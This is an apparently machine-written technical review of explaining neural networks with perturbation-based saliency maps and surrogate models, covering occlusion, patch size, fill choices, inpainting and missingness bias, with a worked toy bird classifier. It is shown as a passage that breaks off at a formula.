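# Perturbation-based saliency maps and interpretable surrogate models for explaining neural networks

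## What a heatmap and a surrogate model each say about a network

Perturbation-based saliency maps and interpretable surrogate models are two ways to explain the output of a trained neural network. A saliency map, or heatmap, is a picture of importance scores laid over an input such as a photograph. A perturbation method produces one by altering parts of the photograph, for instance covering them with grey, and recording how the network's output changes. A surrogate is a second model, simple enough for a person to read, that researchers train to imitate the network. It may be a linear formula, a decision tree or a finite-state automaton (a diagram of states with arrows between them). Both are post hoc, meaning that researchers apply them after training and don't change the network.

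The survey *Explainable Deep Learning: A Field Guide for the Uninitiated* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) sorts explanation methods into three groups. It places heatmaps under "visualization" and surrogates under "distillation", the training of one model on the outputs of another. The third group consists of networks designed to give an explanation along with each output.

People want explanations of neural networks because the networks learn their rules from examples, without anyone writing the rules down, and a bad rule can pass an accuracy test. Cai and Wunder (2023), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, describe classifiers that recognise a class by a watermark because only that class's pictures carried one. Such a classifier does well in the laboratory but can fail elsewhere. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*,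 warn of the same problem in medical imaging, where a model trained on few tissue slides may rely on flaws in image quality that have nothing to do with the disease.

### Scores and access

For each class, the last layer of a neural network classifier produces a raw value called a logit, which can be negative and has no fixed scale. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "bird", "dog" and "boat" become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An explanation concerns one logit or probability at a time, called the score.

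A heatmap can explain either a class's logit or its probability, and the choice can change the map. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as logits of 2, 1 and 0. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, examine how this affects heatmaps made from derivatives. If a feature of the input raises every logit equally, a map of the "bird" logit marks it as important, while a map of the "bird" probability gives it no importance. Two networks with identical probabilities around an input can therefore have very different logit maps. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, except for methods whose signal fades as a probability approaches 1. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) still describes the choice as debated.

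Treating a network as a black box means using only the inputs sent to it and the outputs it returns. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines white-box access as access to everything inside the network, including gradients and activations (the values that the network computes on the way to its output), along with the ability to train it further. Grey-box access lies in between, and under that definition it includes log-probabilities. The literature on image classifiers uses a different boundary. Cai and Wunder, for example, assume that a black-box query returns a number expressing the network's confidence. A perturbation heatmap needs such a number because a label alone stays at "bird" through many alterations and then changes abruptly.

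Sometimes users have to treat a model as a black box. The most powerful generative models run on their providers' computers, as *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) points out, and outsiders can only query them. In other cases a black-box method is simply convenient, since it needs only a model's inputs and outputs and so works equally well on a neural network or a decision forest. The drawback is the number of queries. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026), a paper on adjusting classifiers available only through a paid service, reports that the image-recognition company Clarifai charges $0.0032 per request. At that rate, a heatmap made from 1,000 altered copies of a photograph costs $3.20.

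### Local and global explanation

A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why a network labelled an image "cat" or why a bank's model rejected a loan application. Both examples come from *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2023). A global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour, including any consistent bias in its predictions. Rahman and colleagues say that global explanations are very hard to get, so people usually settle for local ones.

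A perturbation heatmap is local because it applies to a single input. A surrogate model can be local or global. Ras and colleagues use "local approximation" for a surrogate that imitates the network on a small set of similar inputs, and "model translation" for one that imitates it across an entire data set.

Users may infer a model's overall rule from a few local explanations. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this inference mathematically. It starts with all the functions that the model might be, as far as the user knows. The model's prediction for one input rules out every candidate that gives a different value there. The explanation then rules out the candidates that would have come with a different explanation. The paper calls the explanation informative if the remaining candidates can label a random sample of other inputs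 in fewer ways than the candidates left after the prediction alone.

By this standard, many popular methods fail on complex models. If the model may be any decision tree at all, an explanation using Shapley values (each feature's average contribution to the score) puts no limit on how the tree labels other inputs. The same explanation becomes informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. The theorems cover tabular data, with images left to later work. Still, a deep network for photographs is not obviously simple, so anyone who generalises from one heatmap needs a separate reason to think the network behaves simply.

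### The two tasks

A perturbation heatmap shows how a network's score changes when each part of the input is altered. The researcher alters a part, runs the network again and compares the new score with the old one. The simplest version, occlusion, covers one part at a time. The map holds one number for each part, which depends on the kind of alteration, so a grey square and a blur may give different numbers for the same patch.

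A surrogate serves a different purpose, which is to find a simple rule that gives nearly the same outputs as the network. The researcher collects inputs, records the network's output for each, and trains the readable model on those pairs. The network's outputs replace the true labels, even when they are wrong, because the aim is to copy the network. There is a trade-off between keeping the surrogate simple and matching the network closely. Ras and colleagues note that a very deep decision tree may be of no use to a human reader, however well it imitates the network.

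The surrogate makes its own predictions, so anyone can run both models on fresh inputs and see where they disagree. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) adds that this comparison requires a stated region of inputs, since a surrogate may agree with the network across most of a neighbourhood but match it poorly close to the input the user cares about.

Many heatmaps use gradients instead of covering parts of the image. A gradient-based method computes the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score would change if the pixel changed very slightly. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe this as a perturbation of infinitesimal size. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all pixels at once, but it uses the internal weights and so requires white-box access. Cai and Wunder present a method, GEEX,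 that avoids this requirement by estimating gradients from queries alone. A gradient can also mislead where removing the input would not. Cai and Wunder show this with an S-shaped curve of a single variable: on the flat top the slope is almost zero, although the variable alone has raised the score to that level. Gradients can also be noisy. When Samek and colleagues fed successive video frames of a weightlifter to the image network VGG-16, the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself.

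### Why the two families are easily confused

Some surrogate methods begin the same way as a heatmap method. LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, hides random sets of patches in a photograph and runs the network on each altered copy. Its results often appear as coloured patches on the photograph, which a viewer may be unable to tell from an occlusion map.

Covert and colleagues describe each of 26 explanation methods by three choices: how to remove part of the input, which behaviour of the model to examine, and how to summarise the effects. Occlusion and the image version of LIME are nearly alike in the first two. Occlusion replaces hidden parts with zeros, LIME replaces them with default values, and both examine the prediction. For the summary, Occlusion reports the effect of removing each part by itself, whereas LIME fits an additive model, a formula with one weight for each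 visible part.

Ras and colleagues distinguish occlusion methods from distillation methods by their purpose. Occlusion methods aim only to produce heatmaps. Distillation methods may also use occlusion, but they link the results to "a more general representation" of the network's behaviour. For example, Ras and colleagues suggest that one local surrogate can serve a whole set of similar inputs, while a heatmap method must be rerun for each image. This is more plausible for tables, where a column means the same thing in every row, than for photographs, where a patch in the same position may show sky in one picture and a beak in the next.

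*Explainable Deep Learning* proposes that the explanation of a distilled model is a hypothesis about why the network assigned a label. This seems right, because a decision tree that reproduces a network's outputs shows one way of reaching them, and the network may reach them by another. The preprint says that interpreting the distilled model will not give "deep insights" into how the network represents data internally; the journal version drops the word "deep". The surrogate does give predictions about inputs that nobody has tried yet, and these can turn out false.

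An occlusion map is closer to a log of measurements. Each entry records the result of querying the network with one part of the input hidden, and treating that result as the part's importance is a guess. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, makes the related point that LIME and Shapley-value methods are themselves a kind of model on top of the model, so they may be less suitable for justifying high-stakes decisions than methods that show the raw predictions.

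In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove that eight methods, including occlusion, LIME and plain gradients, all fit a linear model to the network in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error. In this account, an occlusion map is also a surrogate, with the map's entries as its weights. Han and colleagues also prove that, unless the network is as simple as the surrogate, an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood fits badly in at least one other (a "no free lunch" theorem).

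The Field Guide's distinction still holds after the proof, but it depends partly on how the reader uses the map. Readers who treat an occlusion map as a list of single changes claim nothing about what happens when two parts are removed together. If they add two entries to predict that result, they are using the map as a surrogate and should check the prediction as they would any surrogate's.

### The bird example

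A toy classifier, small enough to write on one line, allows a comparison of the methods on the same numbers. Its input is a photograph of a bird on a lake, and its score is the probability of "bird". The photograph has three parts: the head H, the body B and the water W. Each has the value 1 if it is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The score is

0.10 + 0.60·max(H, B) + 0.20·W

where max(H, B) is the larger of the two values, so it equals 1 as soon as either the head or the body is visible. Three parts allow eight combinations.

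| Head | Body | Water | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | visible | 0.90 |
| visible | visible | hidden | 0.70 |
| visible | hidden | visible | 0.90 |
| hidden | visible | visible | 0.90 |
| visible | hidden | hidden | 0.70 |
| hidden | visible | hidden | 0.70 |
| hidden | hidden | visible | 0.30 |
| hidden | hidden | hidden | 0.10 |

Heatmaps and surrogates are both meant to recover the network's real rule, which is "head or body, plus some water". A user would want to know that the head and the body can substitute for each other, and that the water raises the score even though it isn't part of the bird. A perturbation method compares rows of the table. For example, hiding the water in the full picture lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.70. A surrogate method looks for a readable formula or tree that reproduces the rows.

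The choice of score affects the relative weights even here. With only two classes, "bird" and "not bird", the difference between their logits is the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, the same table follows the formula −2.20 + 3.04·max(H, B) + 1.35·W. The formula has the same form as before, but the weight of the water is now 44 per cent of the weight of "head or body", compared with a third on the probability scale.

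The toy example is easier to analyze than a real network in two ways. Its score depends only on which parts are visible, whereas a real network's score may also depend on the grey or blur that covers the hidden parts. Its table is also short enough to print in full. A photograph cut into 50 superpixels, which are patches that follow visible edges, has 2^50 combinations of visible and hidden patches, or about 1.1 quadrillion. At Clarifai's price, the complete table would cost about $3.6 trillion, so practical methods query a small sample of combinations and estimate from those.

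## Hiding one part of the input at a time

Occlusion runs the network only on the complete input and on copies with one part hidden, rather than on every combination of visible and hidden parts. A photograph cut into 50 superpixels therefore takes 51 runs instead of 2^50.

### The procedure

Before starting, the researcher chooses the score to explain, the size of the patch and the stride, which is the distance that the patch moves between one position and the next. If the stride is smaller than the patch, neighbouring positions overlap. The researcher also chooses a fill, such as plain grey, which affects the map in ways that the next section covers. The rest is mechanical:

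1. Run the network on the unaltered image and record the score.
2. Cover the top left corner with the patch, run the network on this copy and record the new score.
3. Subtract the new score from the original one.
4. Move the patch by one stride and repeat until it has visited every position.
5. Assemble the differences into a map of the same size as the image.

As a formula, the importance of part i is

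R_i = f(x) − f(x with part i replaced)

where x is the original input and f(x) is its score. A positive value means that the score fell when the part disappeared, so the part supported the class. A negative value means that the score rose. An appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on a gradient-based heatmap method, suggests that regions with negative values may contain evidence for a competing class. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, confirmed on a handwritten digit that removing such pixels raises the score. Colours differ between papers. Red usually marks positive values, but the maps in *Grad-CAM* use blue for them.

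Overlapping patches can give a pixel several values, which can be combined in more than one way. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) adds up the values of all the patches covering a pixel. With a 32-pixel patch and a stride of 16, four patches cover a pixel in the middle of the image but only one covers a pixel in the corner. The sum therefore makes the border look less important, unless the researcher divides it by the number of patches covering each pixel. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) instead assigns each value to the pixel at the centre of its patch and interpolates between the centres.

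Occlusion avoids one weakness of gradients, which are close to zero where a curve is flat. Ancona and colleagues show that, when the fill is zero, the occlusion value of a single variable equals the variable's value times the average gradient between zero and that value. On the S-shaped curve from the previous section, that average includes the steep part below the flat top.

### Zeiler and Fergus

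Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced occlusion in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to find out whether an image classifier recognises an object or relies on its surroundings. Their eight-layer network had learned 1,000 classes from the 1.3 million training photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection. They moved a grey square across test photographs and, at each position, recorded the probability the network assigned to the correct class.

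One photograph showed a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The most probable label was "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the face and left the ball visible.

For another photograph, of a car, Zeiler and Fergus compared the score with the activity in the network's fifth layer. The strongest response in that layer was to text on the car, but the score depended most on the wheel. A strong internal response was therefore a poor guide to what determined the output. The result is less surprising given that the 2014 conference version of *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* gives the correct label as "car wheel". In the remaining example, the strongest response was to faces, while the score for "Afghan hound" depended on the dog.

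Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network locates objects. Three photographs are enough to show that it can do this, but too few to estimate how often it does.

They also used occlusion to test whether the network treats the same body part alike in different pictures. They took five frontal photographs of dogs and covered the right eye in all of them, then the left eye, the nose and random places. Each time, they recorded the direction in which every activation in a layer changed and measured how often these directions disagreed between two photographs. Less disagreement means a more consistent effect.

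| Covered part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| Left eye | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| Nose | 0.079 | 0.069 |
| Random place | 0.107 | 0.073 |

In layer 5, covering an eye or the nose had a more consistent effect than covering a random place. In layer 7, the differences are smaller than the reported uncertainties, perhaps because the upper layers distinguish between breeds, as Zeiler and Fergus suggest. The evidence is weak because the test used only five dogs, and the conference version of the paper omits the test.

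Researchers soon applied the same idea to text. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, deleted one word at a time from film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label. In their most accurate network, "masterpiece" had the highest importance. Negative values helped find errors because they marked words that made the correct label less likely. For example, deleting "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" improved the network's prediction, apparently because the network had treated the word as negative.

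### What a map costs

The number of runs depends on the image size, the patch size and the stride. On a 224 × 224 image, a 32-pixel patch with a stride of 16 has (224 − 32)/16 + 1 = 13 positions in each direction, or 169 in all. A 16-pixel patch with a stride of 8 has 27, or 729 in all. Each map also needs one run on the unaltered image. At Clarifai's price, the two maps cost $0.54 and $2.34. Moving the 32-pixel patch one pixel at a time would take 37,249 altered copies and cost about $119.

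Samek and colleagues produced 2.4 occlusion maps per second for the network VGG-16 and 4.0 for ResNet-50, using 32-pixel patches and a stride of 16. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the layers, produced 204.1 and 188.7 maps per second, but it requires white-box access.

Computing time matters even more in pathology, where a scan of a tissue slide is far larger than an ordinary photograph. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) name computation as one of the main practical constraints on perturbation methods in the field. A slide with a billion pixels holds about 20,000 tiles of 224 by 224 pixels, so hiding each tile once takes about 20,000 runs of the model.

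### Patch size and shape

A larger patch requires less computation but makes the map coarser, and it can also change which regions stand out. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of several sizes and compared the maps by eye. The map concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. The appendix to *Grad-CAM* also compares maps by eye, using squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide on a picture of a cat, and chooses 35 pixels as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

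Schlegel and Hänsch studied patch size more systematically, using a network that labels each pixel of a satellite radar image as floodwater or background. Their score was the average probability of water over the pixels that the network had labelled as water, excluding those under the patch. On images 512 pixels wide, they tried squares 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide, each with and without overlap, and superpixels of matching size. Without overlap, the three sizes of square need 4,096, 256 and 16 altered copies of each image.

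Smaller patches gave smaller scores, as expected, because a 128-pixel square hides a sixteenth of the image and an 8-pixel square hides one part in 4,096. Weak colours on a map may therefore be due only to the small patch size, so maps made with patches of different sizes need separate colour scales. Shape had little effect on the range of scores for patches of the same size.

Large squares also mixed different things. A square over a narrow river covers water and both banks, and you can't tell from its single value which of them mattered. Superpixels reduced this problem because they follow the river's outline. Schlegel and Hänsch consider overlapping 32-pixel squares a good balance between detail and effect on the prediction. But they compared sizes and shapes by eye, and tested faithfulness numerically only for different fills.

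Pihlgren and Främling (2024) report numbers on shape in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*. They explained the predictions of three networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with more than 300 combinations of settings, which took almost a billion runs. To rate a heatmap, they removed pixels from the photograph in steps, once starting with the least important and once with the most important. The rating is the average score in the first sequence minus the average score in the second, in percentage points. With a good heatmap, the score stays high in the first sequence and drops quickly in the second, so a higher rating is better.

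Replacing a grid of 49 squares with about 49 superpixels improved the ratings for every way of calculating importance. In the test closest to plain occlusion, which used only copies of the image with one part hidden or one part visible, the average rating rose from 11.6 to 15.7.

Blending the values at the borders between parts also raised the rating, from 11.6 to 14.4 for squares and from 15.7 to 16.8 for superpixels. Pihlgren and Främling did this by covering each part with a soft-edged patch and giving every pixel a weighted average of the values of the parts around it. The formula for turning scores into importance mattered much less than these choices. Pihlgren and Främling acknowledge that it remains unclear whether people find the higher-rated maps more useful.

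Samek and colleagues instead measured the size of each map's compressed image file, reasoning that a map with less information is easier to read. Their occlusion maps for VGG-16 averaged about 700 bytes, compared with 5,795 for a gradient-based method. A blank map would score even better, so coarse maps do well on this measure whether or not they are correct.

### Redundant evidence

In the bird example, the full picture has a score of 0.90. Occlusion hides each part in turn:

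| Hidden part | New score | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Body | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Water | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The map marks only the water, even though the bird contributes 0.60 to the score and the water 0.20. A reader would probably conclude, wrongly, that the classifier ignores the bird and recognises it by the lake. Every measurement in the table is correct, but whenever one half of the bird is hidden, the other half keeps the score up.

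*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) relates occlusion to Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over many combinations, whereas occlusion measures it only when everything else is visible. According to the paper, occlusion gives an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value if the features inside the patch are independent of those outside. But statistical independence is not enough. The toy bird's head and body can be visible or hidden independently of each other, and occlusion still misses the 0.60 that the head adds when the body is hidden.

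*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this weakness with a small network whose output stops rising once either of two inputs is on. When both inputs are on, switching off only one of them doesn't change the output, and the gradient is also zero.

Real classifiers show the same behaviour. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, removed a zebra's head from a photograph of two zebras and gave the edited image to five well-known networks. The largest drop in the probability of "zebra" was from 0.9805 to 0.9711. Removing parts of the body instead changed the probability by less than 0.01 in every network. Measuring the change in logits rather than probabilities did not always solve the problem, and it doesn't in the bird example, where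 hiding the head leaves the log-odds unchanged.

Gu and Tresp also give an example similar to the lake, in which a map made by hiding one patch at a time marked the background grass in a photograph of a tiger as relevant. They suspect that hiding part of the tiger barely affected the score, so the small drop from hiding some grass stood out. If the software scales the colours to the largest value on the map, even a tiny drop can appear in the strongest colour.

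A larger patch sometimes helps. One that covers the whole toy bird lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.30, so its importance is 0.60. This works only if the redundant parts are close together. For example, a single square can't cover two zebras at opposite ends of a picture without hiding most of what is between them. The more general remedy is to hide several parts at once, in many combinations.

Pihlgren and Främling's ratings suggest that hiding combinations of parts helps in practice. Hiding one part at a time had an average rating of 13.3, compared with 25.6 for averaging scores over thousands of random combinations. Much of the gain comes from the extra runs. With only 50 random combinations, which take about as much computation as occlusion, the rating was 16.0 for averages and 6.8 for a fitted linear model.

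The right answer depends on the question. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tests heatmap methods on images with two patches, either of which is enough for the prediction, and considers it desirable for a method to credit both. That is reasonable if the user wants to know what evidence the network can use. If the user wants to know what would happen if only the head disappeared, the answer should be zero.

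### Parts that matter only together

Occlusion makes the opposite error when the network needs several parts at once. Suppose the toy classifier required both the head and the body, so that its score was 0.10 + 0.60·min(H, B) + 0.20·W, where min(H, B) is the smaller of the two values. The full picture would still have a score of 0.90. Hiding either the head or the body would lower it to 0.30. Occlusion would therefore give the head and the body an importance of 0.60 each, and the water 0.20. These add up to 1.40, although hiding everything would lower the score by only 0.80.

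*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) traces such errors to interaction effects, the terms of a function that involve several variables jointly. Occlusion gives the full interaction effect to every variable involved. In the altered example, the interaction is worth 0.60, and the head and the body each receive all of it.

The same rule explains the zeros in the original example. For values of 0 and 1, max(H, B) equals H + B − H·B, so the head and the body each have an individual effect of 0.60, and their interaction is −0.60. Occlusion assigns the full −0.60 to both, which cancels their individual effects. Patches add another error because every pixel under a patch receives the same credit, including pixels not involved in the interaction.

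Ancona and colleagues measured how much these errors affect predictions about removing several parts together. They chose random sets of pixels or words, added up the importance values in each set, and compared the sum with the actual change in the score when the whole set was removed. Occlusion is exact by construction when only one part is removed. As the sets grew, the correlation between the sums and the actual changes fell steadily in all their experiments. It stayed fairly high for medium-sized sets in simple networks, and a very shallow network for film reviews behaved almost like a linear formula. In the bird example, the importance values of the head and the body add up to zero, but removing both lowers the score by 0.60.

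## Choosing what to put in place of the hidden part

An occlusion map depends on what replaces the hidden pixels, because most image networks need a value for every pixel. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers, and a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, needs all of them. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) points out that text is easier, because deleting a word removes it from the input.

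*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) describes three ways to find out what a classifier would predict if part of the input were unknown. The first is to label the part as unknown, which only a few classifiers allow. The second is to train a new classifier on inputs that lack that part, which is not feasible for every patch of every photograph. The third is to replace the part with other values.

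Replacing part of an input destroys the original signal and creates a new one, which Schlegel and Hänsch name as one of the largest difficulties in choosing replacement values. The change in the model's score combines both effects, so the two cannot be separated from that number alone.

In the bird example, suppose that the fill is a flat blue-grey that the toy classifier treats as water. The full picture has a score of 0.90, and covering each part in turn gives these results:

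| Covered part | Head | Body | Water | Score | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Body | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Water | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The map is blank, even though hiding the water with a neutral fill lowers the score by 0.20. The fill that produced the blank map causes a different error in a photograph of a bird on dry land, which has a score of 0.70. Covering the bird's head with that fill adds what the model treats as water and raises the score to 0.90. The head therefore gets an importance of −0.20, which wrongly suggests that it is evidence against "bird".

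Even a fill that resembles no particular object can make a region seem more important than it is. Masked images are often out-of-distribution, or unlike anything in the training data, and the network's scores for them may be erratic. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) describe a freight car that a classifier recognised with a probability of 0.832. A grey patch over part of the car lowered the probability to 0.391. Greying out parts of the background while leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003. Filling the same areas with realistic content caused a smaller drop, so the grey itself probably caused much of the effect.

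### Simple fills

Filling with a constant colour takes the least computation and gives the same map every time. Black is popular because people assume that values near zero are neutral, while the usual grey is the average colour of ImageNet. Jain and colleagues find no clear justification for either. Covering a part that already has the fill colour hardly changes the image, so that part's importance will be low even if the network relies on it. The colour can also lead the network to a wrong class. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023) blacked out prairie grouse in photographs, which the network then often labelled "black grouse".

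The outline of the covered region can also reveal the object's class. Balasubramanian and Feizi hid objects behind masks cut to their exact shape, then cut the masks into quarters and moved the quarters to opposite corners. With black or grey masks, accuracy for some classes, such as T-shirts, was higher with the intact mask than with the scrambled one, even though the scrambled mask could leave parts of the object visible.

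The researcher can fill the hidden part with the average value of a chosen class instead of a general grey. In flood mapping, for example, the researcher can fill a patch with the average for dry land to see how the model's output would change if the patch were ordinary land. This gives the fill a clear meaning, but it requires labelled data and makes the saliency map a comparison with that one class.

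Blurring a region keeps its rough colours and avoids hard edges. Jain and colleagues found that it distorted predictions less than a constant colour did. The drawback is that a blurred object may still be recognisable. Agarwal and Nguyen covered the bird in 1,000 photographs with four fills and counted how many the network Inception-v3 still labelled correctly:

| Fill over the bird | Correct labels |
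|---|---|
| None | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

On a separate set of 2,000 photographs, the network still assigned the correct class an average probability of 0.32 after the entire image was blurred, compared with 0.001 for a random guess among 1,000 classes. A region may therefore receive a low importance score only because blurring it did not hide the evidence it contains.

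Noise hides the most in this table, but its low rate does not make it neutral, because it may push the network towards another class. Schlegel and Hänsch's flood-mapping network, for example, labelled regions filled with random noise as water, whatever the regions had shown before. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* cites a handwritten-digit classifier that made a prediction with 91 per cent confidence on an image of pure noise.

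Shuffling the pixels inside a patch keeps its colours but destroys their arrangement, which helps show whether the network depends on shapes and edges. But in an even stretch of sky or water, shuffling changes almost nothing, so the map may show little importance there even if the network uses the colour.

Patches from other images have natural textures and are easy to obtain from a data set. But their edges do not match the surroundings, and they may contain an object, possibly one of the class under study. Researchers therefore repeat the procedure with several patches and average the results.

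### Generated content

An inpainting model is a network trained to fill in missing regions of an image with content that fits the visible surroundings. Agarwal and Nguyen used one, DeepFill-v1, which removed birds more thoroughly than blur or grey did and left a believable background. The remaining 8.9 per cent of correct labels is not necessarily a failure of the inpainting, since the setting alone may suggest the species.

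Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, compared six fills on 1,971 ImageNet photographs. Three fills (a constant colour, blur and random colours) ignored how the hidden region should fit into the picture. The other three (an average of the neighbouring pixels and two neural networks that complete images) worked from the visible pixels. These three gave maps more concentrated on the labelled object, and the stronger network left the least importance outside the object's bounding box. Chang and colleagues suspect that the simpler fills trigger edge-detecting filters in the classifier's early layers. Their measure assumes that the classifier should rely on the object. The toy bird classifier uses the lake, so a map confined to the bird would score well even though it was wrong.

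Inpainting has its own errors. A model that sees only the foreground may fill in the background incorrectly. Agarwal and Nguyen found that DeepFill-v1 filled the space around birds with feathers and beaks. Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that if the researcher hides a dog's snout, the model may paint another snout. In the bird example, it would probably give the visible body a new head and restore the missing piece of lake. All three importance scores would then be zero again, even though the picture would look natural. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem* adds that an image that looks plausible to a person may still lie outside the training distribution.

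The model also has to suit the subject. *IBO* (2024), a study of tissue slides, fills hidden regions with generated non-cancerous tissue. This comparison is sensible for a network that detects cancer, but it isn't neutral, because it replaces possible evidence of cancer with evidence of its absence. Choosing the fill takes some knowledge of pathology, and a network that distinguishes one kind of tumour from another might need a different one.

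Inpainting also adds computing time. DeepFill-v1 takes about 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor. Agarwal and Nguyen moved their occlusion patch to 4,356 positions (66 × 66), so the inpainting alone would take almost 15 minutes per map at that speed.

### Averaging over plausible values

A single generated fill shows one thing that could have been in the hidden place. Prediction difference analysis, which Zintgraf and colleagues adapted to image networks from an earlier method, averages over many. It estimates the probability of class c without part i as

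p(c | x without i) = Σ_v p(v | rest of x) · p(c | x with v in place of i)

where v runs over all possible contents of the hidden part. The first factor is how likely that content is given the rest of the image, and the second is the network's prediction with that content in place. The importance of the part is the "weight of evidence":

WE_i = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without i)

where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p).

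Suppose part of the lake in the bird example is hidden, and the surrounding shoreline makes water likely. If nine out of ten plausible fills show water and one shows grass, the average score is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.88. The weight of evidence is then log₂ 9 − log₂ 7.33, or about 0.30. If the researcher instead draws patches from unrelated photographs, and only two out of ten show water, the average falls to 0.74 and the weight of evidence rises to 1.66.

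Zintgraf and colleagues compared both ways of sampling. One took patches from the same position in other images. The other drew values from a normal distribution conditioned on the surrounding pixels, and it produced maps more closely focused on the object. With conditional sampling, they explain, a part stands out only if it matters to the prediction and is hard to guess from its neighbours. They regard the second condition as an advantage because it plays down redundant pixels. It is a disadvantage for a user who wants to know whether the network relies on the lake, because the lake is easy to guess and so gets a low value even though the network uses it.

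In practice, the method uses ten samples instead of the full sum. Zintgraf and colleagues used patches of 10 × 10 pixels and a window of 14 × 14 pixels for the surroundings. On the hardware of the time, one map took an average of 20 minutes for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG. Moving the patch one pixel at a time across a 224 × 224 pixel image gives 46,225 positions, or 462,250 runs of the network at ten samples each. At Clarifai's price from the first section, the map would cost about $1,480.

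A normal distribution is a crude model of what photographs contain. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) replaces it with a neural network, trained on ImageNet, that samples each patch based on a surrounding area three times as wide. The paper also points out that Chang and colleagues' strongest inpainting model always returns the same fill for the same surroundings. Using that model therefore means trying only one value, even though Chang and colleagues start from the averaging formula.

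### Contradictory maps from one network

Schlegel and Hänsch tested five fills on their flood-mapping network, keeping the radar images and the 32-pixel patches the same.

| Fill | What the maps emphasised |
|---|---|
| Lowest value in the image channel | Land more than water |
| Average value of land | Water, counting for or against the prediction depending on the scene |
| Random value based on the surroundings | Similar to the average value of land, but more varied |
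| Patch from another image | Similar to the average value of land, with stronger contrast |
| Shuffled pixels | Shorelines |

The lowest value gave misleading maps because calm water reflects little of the radar signal back to the satellite. A very dark patch on land therefore looks like water to the network and disturbs its predictions nearby, so the land seemed important mainly because of the fill. When Schlegel and Hänsch replaced regions in the order of importance given by these maps, the network's performance changed little for a long time and dropped sharply only once they reached the water.

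Replacing water with the average value of land had opposite effects in two groups of images with large areas of water. It made the network more confident about the remaining water in one group and less confident in the other. Schlegel and Hänsch attribute this to differences in texture and contrast between the scenes.

Three of the five fills gave broadly similar maps, but this is weak confirmation. Most of the data set is land, so a random local value or a patch from another image usually looks like land too, and the three fills are in effect the same test.

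The maps contradict one another if a reader takes them to show what the network "looks at", because the answer for the same image can be "land", "water" or "the shoreline". The study's numerical test did not show that any of the five fills is the most faithful in general.

### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues introduced the term missingness bias for the systematic shift that a fill causes in a network's predictions. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, state it as a formula. They hide each part of every input with a fixed probability and compare how often the network predicts each class before and after:

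bias = Σ_c q(c) · ln(q(c) / p(c))

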